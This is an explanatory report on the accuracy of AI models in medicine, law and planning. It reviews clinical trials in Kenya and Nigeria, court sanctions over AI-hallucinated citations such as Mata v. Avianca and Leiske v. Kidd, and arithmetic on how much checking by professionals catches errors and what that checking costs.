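Wu and colleagues are more independent of the large developers, though some report consulting for companies such as Google and Meta. They gave 30 of their 100 cases to ten internists, who could search the internet and medical references but not use AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists on safety, and the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average model also gave a more complete plan than the internists did. Comparing the best of 31 models with the average of ten doctors somewhat favors the models, since the best of the ten doctors might have done as well.

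In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a larger, randomized study with 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They report that AI assistance reduced harm. Combining the physician's plan with everything GPT-5.4 recommended would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so the physicians evidently added things the model had left out.

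Models do poorly on some written tests. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general models on 29 standardized cases, revealing each case in stages. Medical students scored the answers against a reference manual. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models often failed to handle diagnostic situations properly. A doctor has to list the possible diseases before choosing among them, and the final answer can be right even if the list was poor.

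### Models in working clinics

Results from real patients are more modest. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of the clinicians, GPT-4o checked their notes in the background and showed a red alert when it classified something as wrong or dangerous.

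The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate favored GPT-4o, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. However, the experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the assisted notes as more appropriate.

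They also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent neutral. Of the remaining 42 alerts, they rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

The main benefit of such a system may be catching omissions. Njeri, a clinician in the trial, told Michigan Public (2026) about a boy whose condition she would have missed on any other day. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

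*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured harm more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after a language model commented on it. An on-site physician examined and treated the same patient, then graded both plans without knowing which was which. Because the physicians had examined the patients themselves, they could notice things missing from the notes.

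Here too, omissions outnumbered wrong actions, even before the model was involved:

| Plans without the model (% of patients) | Something missing | Something wrong or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 43 | 19 |
| Medication | 38 | 21 |
| Care instructions | 41 | 5 |

The model made little difference. Missing medications fell by 2.5 percentage points and missing instructions by 2.2, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Wrong diagnoses and wrong medications stayed about the same.

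The physicians also estimated how much healthy life each patient would lose by following the health worker's plan instead of the physician's. The average loss was about 42 days without the model and about 6 days lower with it, but the margin of error was roughly 29 days either way. The change was slightly clearer among the worst plans. About 3 percent of the original plans carried the most severe expected losses, and the model's comments reduced that share by around one percentage point, which was borderline statistically significant.

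For 59 patients, academic doctors graded the same plans from the written notes alone. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for plans revised with the model. The physicians who had seen those patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could be chance. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known which patients would not keep up the treatment. If the second explanation is right, every test that grades written plans, including HealthBench and NOHARM, could overstate how much a model helps.

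In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, another study from Nigeria, clinicians rated answers written with GPT's help as safer, but they agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they rated. Their agreement on safety was only 0.44 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both field studies ended by mid-2025, so they could not include the models that did best on the newer written tests. The clinicians in both studies also had less training than doctors and might therefore have had more to gain from a good assistant.

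### Rare and severe errors

A model can score better than a doctor on average and still occasionally make a mistake that no doctor would make. One fatal piece of advice in 10,000 answers would barely change any score described here. NOHARM's original safety score caps the harm counted in each case at that of one severe error, so a plan with three severe errors scores the same as a plan with one.

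Small studies can't rule such errors out. If an event never happens among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers linked no serious event to GPT-4o among the 4,693 patients analyzed in its group. The true rate could still be 3 / 4,693, or about 0.06 percent, which would be some 640 people in a million. Agweyu and colleagues accordingly warn that their trial was too small to detect rare harms. Studying even modest effects on deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

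Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a system is widely used. The Decoder reports that doctors tried OpenAI's product for clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6 percent of the responses safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4 percent is about 28 responses. At that rate, a million responses would include 4,000 failures, though many of them might be trivial.

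Doctors make rare and severe errors too, so this objection doesn't show that they are safer. Without the model, the Nigerian health workers' plans risked lasting harm to about 9 percent of patients. But a mistake that one doctor tends to make affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a flaw in a popular model can recur in every clinic that uses it. For written advice on difficult outpatient questions, the best systems probably make fewer harmful errors than a generalist working alone. The evidence doesn't yet show whether this improves patients' health, or whether it holds for errors too rare to appear in a hundred cases.

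### Severity in law and planning

Law and planning have plenty of error counts but much less information about the consequences of those errors. AA-Omniscience, VLAIR, UPBench and AECBench do not weight an error by how much it would harm a client or an owner. The test of everyday legal problems by Curran and colleagues comes closer, because it separates serious errors from small slips. But it judges seriousness by how badly the answer misstated the law, and a bad misstatement can be harmless if the client's case doesn't depend on it.

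A legal or planning version of the harm scale would need to cover money, time and whether the damage is reversible. The injured cyclist's wrong filing date would rank near the top, because a missed deadline usually can't be undone. In planning, the harm depends largely on when someone notices the error. A side setback one foot short takes minutes to correct on a drawing, but after the builder has poured the foundation, the owner may have to apply for an adjustment or move a wall.

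## Who must check a model's answer, and how well people check

A professional who relies on a model's answer is responsible for any mistakes in it, whatever caused them. This duty is most explicit for lawyers, and since 2023 judges have applied it to hundreds of filings that cited invented or misdescribed law. Some of their rulings describe step by step how a check failed, which is useful to planners and doctors too.

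### What a signature certifies

When American lawyers sign a court filing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe existing law supports its arguments. In federal courts this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than language models. Many state courts have a similar rule.

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel applied Rule 11 to lawyers' use of ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers had researched the law with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases, several of which did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Castel wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

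The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to every judge falsely credited with one of six nonexistent opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) quotes Castel's view that sanctions might have been unnecessary if the lawyers had told the truth soon after the airline's side questioned the cases.

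The leading English authority is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. Ayinde's lawyers had cited five fake cases against a London council, and Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there is no accepted explanation of where they came from. In Al-Haroun's claim against a bank, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. Al-Haroun had done that research himself, and his solicitor relied on it.

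ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) describes the judgment as guidance on lawyers' duties when they use AI for research, and on what courts can do when lawyers breach those duties. Sanctions can range from public admonishment to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

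The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible about how much to check. It is advice and does not bind courts. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion as saying that the level of verification needed "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task." The opinion also makes a firm's managers responsible for setting clear policies on using generative AI.

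Courts are stricter with lawyers once a document is ready to file. Florida now requires anyone who signs a filing to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The rule applies to every authority, including those a lawyer found in a printed book. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special certificate for AI and decided against it.

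Judges can sanction a lawyer for false citations without establishing that a model wrote them. In July 2026, a federal appeals court in the southeastern states sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations. He would say only that the material "did not come from a verified review" of the opinions. The judges suspected AI but applied the same standard whether he had used it or made the citations up himself, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). They ordered him to pay the other side's fees for the sanctions work and referred him to the court's conduct committee.

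Lawyers who buy a specialist tool, rather than its vendor, are still responsible for checking its answers. In an April 2026 case, counsel admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and Vaquill quotes the court as warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

It can be harder to say which lawyer on a team is responsible for checking. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge was evidently more lenient with local counsel because the draft arrived late.

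### A case that no court decided

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a 14-year-old boy's challenge to his prosecution for an offense he allegedly committed at 11. A senior prosecutor had decided in April to continue the case. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J*, which does not exist.

The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after the prosecutor made it. The false case had been in the file for more than five months when the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers on October 7. By October 15, the prosecutor was explaining the citation in a witness statement.

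The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision with a similar name, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions weren't in that case either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference, because the propositions they had to consider were not wrong in law.

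The judgment does not mention AI. The CPS attributed the error to legal research on the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood a search had returned an AI summary containing the fictional case. If that is right, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using a language model. The CPS already had a policy that limited the use of AI and required human checks for accuracy.

It was also the second such case for the CPS that year. In July, another judge described two nonexistent authorities in an extradition appeal. The CPS had included them in its grounds of opposition, and a junior barrister carried them into a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody noticed them when a judge first considered the appeal. The same barrister later questioned them, shortly before the opponents did. According to the AI Incident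 Database, the CPS blamed inadequate checking by a reviewing lawyer.

### Real cases, false descriptions

The other instructive case of late 2026 is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware over who should pay legal fees in advance. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but did not change the descriptions of the cases.

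He then insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. Most of them do seem to have been real. The judge's order, Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, mentions fictitious citations but gives a real case as its example. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that a company's managers usually have a financial stake aligned with it, but *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

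A search for the case name would have found *Perconti*, but only someone who opened the opinion could discover the error. The lawyer had a second chance to do so after his opponents told him where to look. An Oregon federal court had already dealt with a similar "correction" in December 2025. Lawyers in that case deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established, and the court called it a coverup.

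The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running a pilot of the tool, according to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and he filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote in her July order that the duty is nondelegable, so a lawyer cannot discharge it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program."

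Delaware's version of Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for such a violation. This firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and had trained more than 200 employees. In November the court accepted those safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not sanction the firm. It ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not require more training because he was already teaching it.

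His clients had won the underlying dispute in February. The false law did not change the result in either case, so neither the penalty nor the criticism depended on proof that anyone had lost because of it.

### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known list of such decisions. It held about 712 at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the list held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American.

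The entries are court decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, and most do not involve a sanctioned lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the list and counted the American ones:

| American entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers with a penalty or fee award above $1 | 158 |

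The median payment was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the tools are getting worse.

But the number of reported cases depends on several things:

Reported cases = filings that use AI × share with a false citation × share that someone catches × share that a court writes about

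The number of reported cases of false citations can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers use AI in 1,000 filings one year, that 10 percent contain a false citation, and that courts catch and report half of those. That makes 50 cases. The next year, lawyers use better tools in 10,000 filings, and 2 percent contain a false citation. If courts still catch and report half, the count doubles to 100, although the error rate has fallen by four-fifths. Judges and opponents have presumably also become more suspicious since 2023, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

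Charlotin's list can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Charlotin also warns that it does not track every fake citation. Invented cases are probably over-represented, because an opponent can expose one with a single search, while a misdescription of a real case is more likely to go unnoticed.

Totals for British cases depend on what each source counts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed ones. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau's total covers a shorter period and a smaller territory, but it also includes other misuse of AI, such as a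 police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement intended to make a judge weep.

About 64 percent of Lee's entries concern people who represented themselves and 18 percent concern lawyers. Lee, a barrister, points out that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Lawyers may check more carefully, or they may file fewer documents in the tribunals that publish such decisions.

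### Planning and medicine

Planners and doctors have a similar responsibility, but they usually have no opponent who is paid to find their mistakes. That alone could explain why most of the publicized cases come from courts.

In September 2024, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, issued guidance asking anyone who uses AI to create or alter evidence for an appeal to disclose this and accept responsibility for the evidence's factual accuracy. An inspector who receives a labeled statement knows which passages to read with suspicion, but the label, like the certificate that the American appeals court rejected, does not verify them.

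In an American city, the applicant's drawings go to a plan reviewer who works with the local code every day and has a fair chance of catching a side setback that is a foot short. If the reviewer misses it, the owner can't count on the permit as a defense, because a permit issued by mistake generally does not authorize a violation. An architect or surveyor who stamped the drawings may also have to answer to a licensing board. Most American planners have no license, so their employer or client has to decide how carefully they must check.

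Doctors' duty to check a model's answer comes from the ordinary standard of care. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the resulting care. A doctor who follows a model's suggestion must be able to justify doing so on medical grounds, just as they would if they departed from a guideline.

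Pharmacists and nurses also check prescriptions. They can question a daily dose of methotrexate, but they may never see the consultation in which a model failed to suggest a test. Most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions, so the person who examined the patient must do much of the checking.

### Forty citations

A small error rate can affect a large share of documents. Suppose that a brief has 40 citations and that each is wrong with a probability of 2 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

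1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The brief contains 0.8 wrong citations on average, which sounds much less alarming. For an unchecked brief to have less than a 1 percent chance of containing any error, the model would have to get no more than one citation in 4,000 wrong.

A check reduces the risk in proportion to the share of errors it catches, but few checks catch everything:

| Share of wrong citations that the check catches | Chance that at least one remains |
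|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

Confirming that all 40 cases exist would help only a little. If three-quarters of the wrong citations led to real cases, roughly the share that Fan and colleagues found for Claude's research papers, there would still be a 45 percent chance of at least one error.

Checking a sample doesn't help much either. If a lawyer reads 10 of the 40 cases carefully and finds nothing wrong, there is still a 45 percent chance that at least one of the other 30 contains an error.

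That result depends on the errors being independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a model that knows little about an area of law will make several mistakes in the same brief. Suppose instead that nine briefs in ten have no errors at all, and that in the tenth each citation has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but only about 10 percent of briefs contain an error. Checking 10 citations in a bad brief would find at least one error 89 percent of the time. A lawyer who finds one false citation should therefore suspect all the others, which is the opposite of what the lawyer in *Leiske* did.

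### How well people check

Reported cases can't show how often checks catch errors, because a successful check leaves no court record, but they do show how checks fail. In *Mata*, the lawyer asked the model that had made the error to confirm its answer. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* trusted the client, and the barrister in the extradition appeal trusted an earlier document. In *Leiske*, three people handled the citations, but the false descriptions remained.

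Adding readers helps only if each one opens the sources. Two readers who work independently and each catch 75 percent of the errors would together catch about 94 percent, leaving a 5 percent chance of an error in the brief with 40 citations. If the second reader assumes that the first has checked the sources, the chance stays at 18 percent. It may rise if the first reader checks less carefully because someone else will look later.

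Careful readers make mistakes even when they have a short list of claims to check and no court deadline. The two students who checked claims for Fan and colleagues worked under these conditions, and they disagreed on 7.5 percent of the yes-or-no questions about content. One of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 3.75 percent, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

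Omissions are even harder to catch. Even the government lawyers who compare the states' unemployment insurance laws overlooked many provisions, so a professional with much less time is unlikely to find everything a model's answer leaves out.

Better models may also make people worse at checking. At a 2 percent error rate, a lawyer who checks every citation finds a mistake in more than half of all briefs, which is a good reason to keep checking. At 0.2 percent, errors turn up in about one brief in 13, so a lawyer might check for months, find nothing, and be tempted to stop. Whether the improvement outweighs the lost vigilance depends on how far the error rate falls and what share of errors readers used to catch. If they used to catch less than 90 percent, a tenfold fall in errors leaves them better off even if they stop checking altogether.

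People can also reject advice they should have taken, which may partly explain why a model's comments improved care plans so little in the Nigerian clinics. A good checker has to recognize correct advice as well as errors.

An office can fairly easily measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Someone could plant five false descriptions of real cases in a practice brief, give it to the usual reviewer, and count how many the reviewer marks. The test would have to imitate normal conditions, because a reviewer who knows about it will read more slowly than usual.

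### When checking costs more than the work

A model saves time only if

time to draft with the model + time to check + time to repair errors < time to do the work unaided

Take an invented brief with 40 citations that would take a lawyer 20 hours to research and write. With a model, drafting takes 4 hours, which leaves 16 hours, or 960 minutes, for everything else. If 2 percent of the citations are wrong and each takes an hour to replace, repairs take 48 minutes on average. The lawyer can then spend up to

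(960 − 48) / 40 ≈ 23 minutes

on each citation before the model costs more time than it saves.

| Check on each citation | Time for 40 | Total with the model | Saved against 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the case name, 1 minute | 40 minutes | about 5½ hours | about 14½ hours |
| Read the relevant passage, 10 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | about 11½ hours | about 8½ hours |
| Read the whole opinion and later cases, 30 minutes | 20 hours | about 25 hours | none, and about 5 hours lost |

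The comparison in the last row is somewhat unfair because it holds the model's work to a higher standard than the lawyer's own. Spending 30 minutes on each of 40 cases takes 20 hours, so a lawyer who did that could not also have written the brief unaided in that time. Someone who finds a case by reading it has already done much of the checking. A model can save the time spent searching and writing, but the lawyer still has to read the cases.

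Using a model and checking its answer takes longer than working without one if the check repeats the whole task. If a planner knows where Portland's table of setbacks is, opening it takes perhaps two minutes, and asking a model first raises that to three. The model is useful when the planner doesn't know which chapter to open, or when its answer includes an overlay zone the planner had forgotten.

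The same is true when the main danger is an omission. To be sure that a report on a company's contracts has missed nothing, a lawyer has to read the contracts. To know whether a treatment plan lacks a necessary step, a clinician has to think through the patient's condition independently. One way around this is for the professional to do the work first and then use the model to check it, as in the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics. The model may then catch something the professional missed, though the professional has to spend time dismissing its mistakes.

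Software can take over the most tedious part of checking. Charlotin has used the database to develop an automated reference checker, and Demir found that requiring a second model's agreement halved the share of wrong citations. Such tools reduce the number of errors that reach a human reader, but the same people are still responsible for any that remain.

### Whether the duty defeats the purpose

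A lawyer could reasonably object that a tool is of little use if its every statement needs checking. Partners don't reread every case that an experienced associate cites. They learn whose work to trust and focus on the arguments that matter most. On this view, a duty to check everything demands as much checking of a model that is right 98 percent of the time as of one that is right half the time, and clients pay for the extra work.

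The graded approach in Opinion 512 makes sense for an internal memo or a first list of ideas, where a false lead wastes a few minutes. People treat other sources the same way. But a model differs from an associate in ways that weaken the comparison. An associate would know whether they had read a case, and would probably lose the job for inventing one. A model has no such stake, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a citation is real.

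Courts also have a reason to require the check no matter how good the model is. A lawyer who skips it saves time, but other people have to deal with any mistake. The opponent has to search for cases that don't exist, and a judge has to write an opinion about it. In a criminal case, the mistake can harm a defendant. Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, said of the boy's prosecution that the failure takes on another aspect when the professional works for the state, "because the power of the state is immense."

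Ordinary fines would not make up for this. Suppose that reading the relevant passages of 40 cases takes 6 hours 40 minutes, at $300 an hour. The check costs $2,000. If an unchecked brief has a 55 percent chance of containing an error, and one faulty brief in ten leads to the median payment of $3,000, the expected penalty is

0.55 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $165

A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check. The figures for cost and detection are invented, but the gap is wide enough to explain why some judges impose heavier penalties. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

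The duty to check is narrower than the objection supposes, since it covers only what lawyers put before a court, and it existed before anyone used a model. Judges have been fairly welcoming to the tools themselves. Legal Futures quotes the judge in the extradition appeal, who wrote that more use of AI in legal work "may be both necessary and beneficial". The courts have the better argument on citations, because the cited passage is usually short and the lawyer ought to have read it anyway. The objection is stronger for omissions, because no reasonable amount of checking can guarantee that a long document is complete.

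Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, not perfection. A lawyer who catches 90 percent of the errors in briefs like the one above will still file a false citation in about one brief in 13. How the lawyer responds to the error then matters a good deal. In February 2026, one federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The court that ordered the six-month suspensions made a similar point, and told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose its source.
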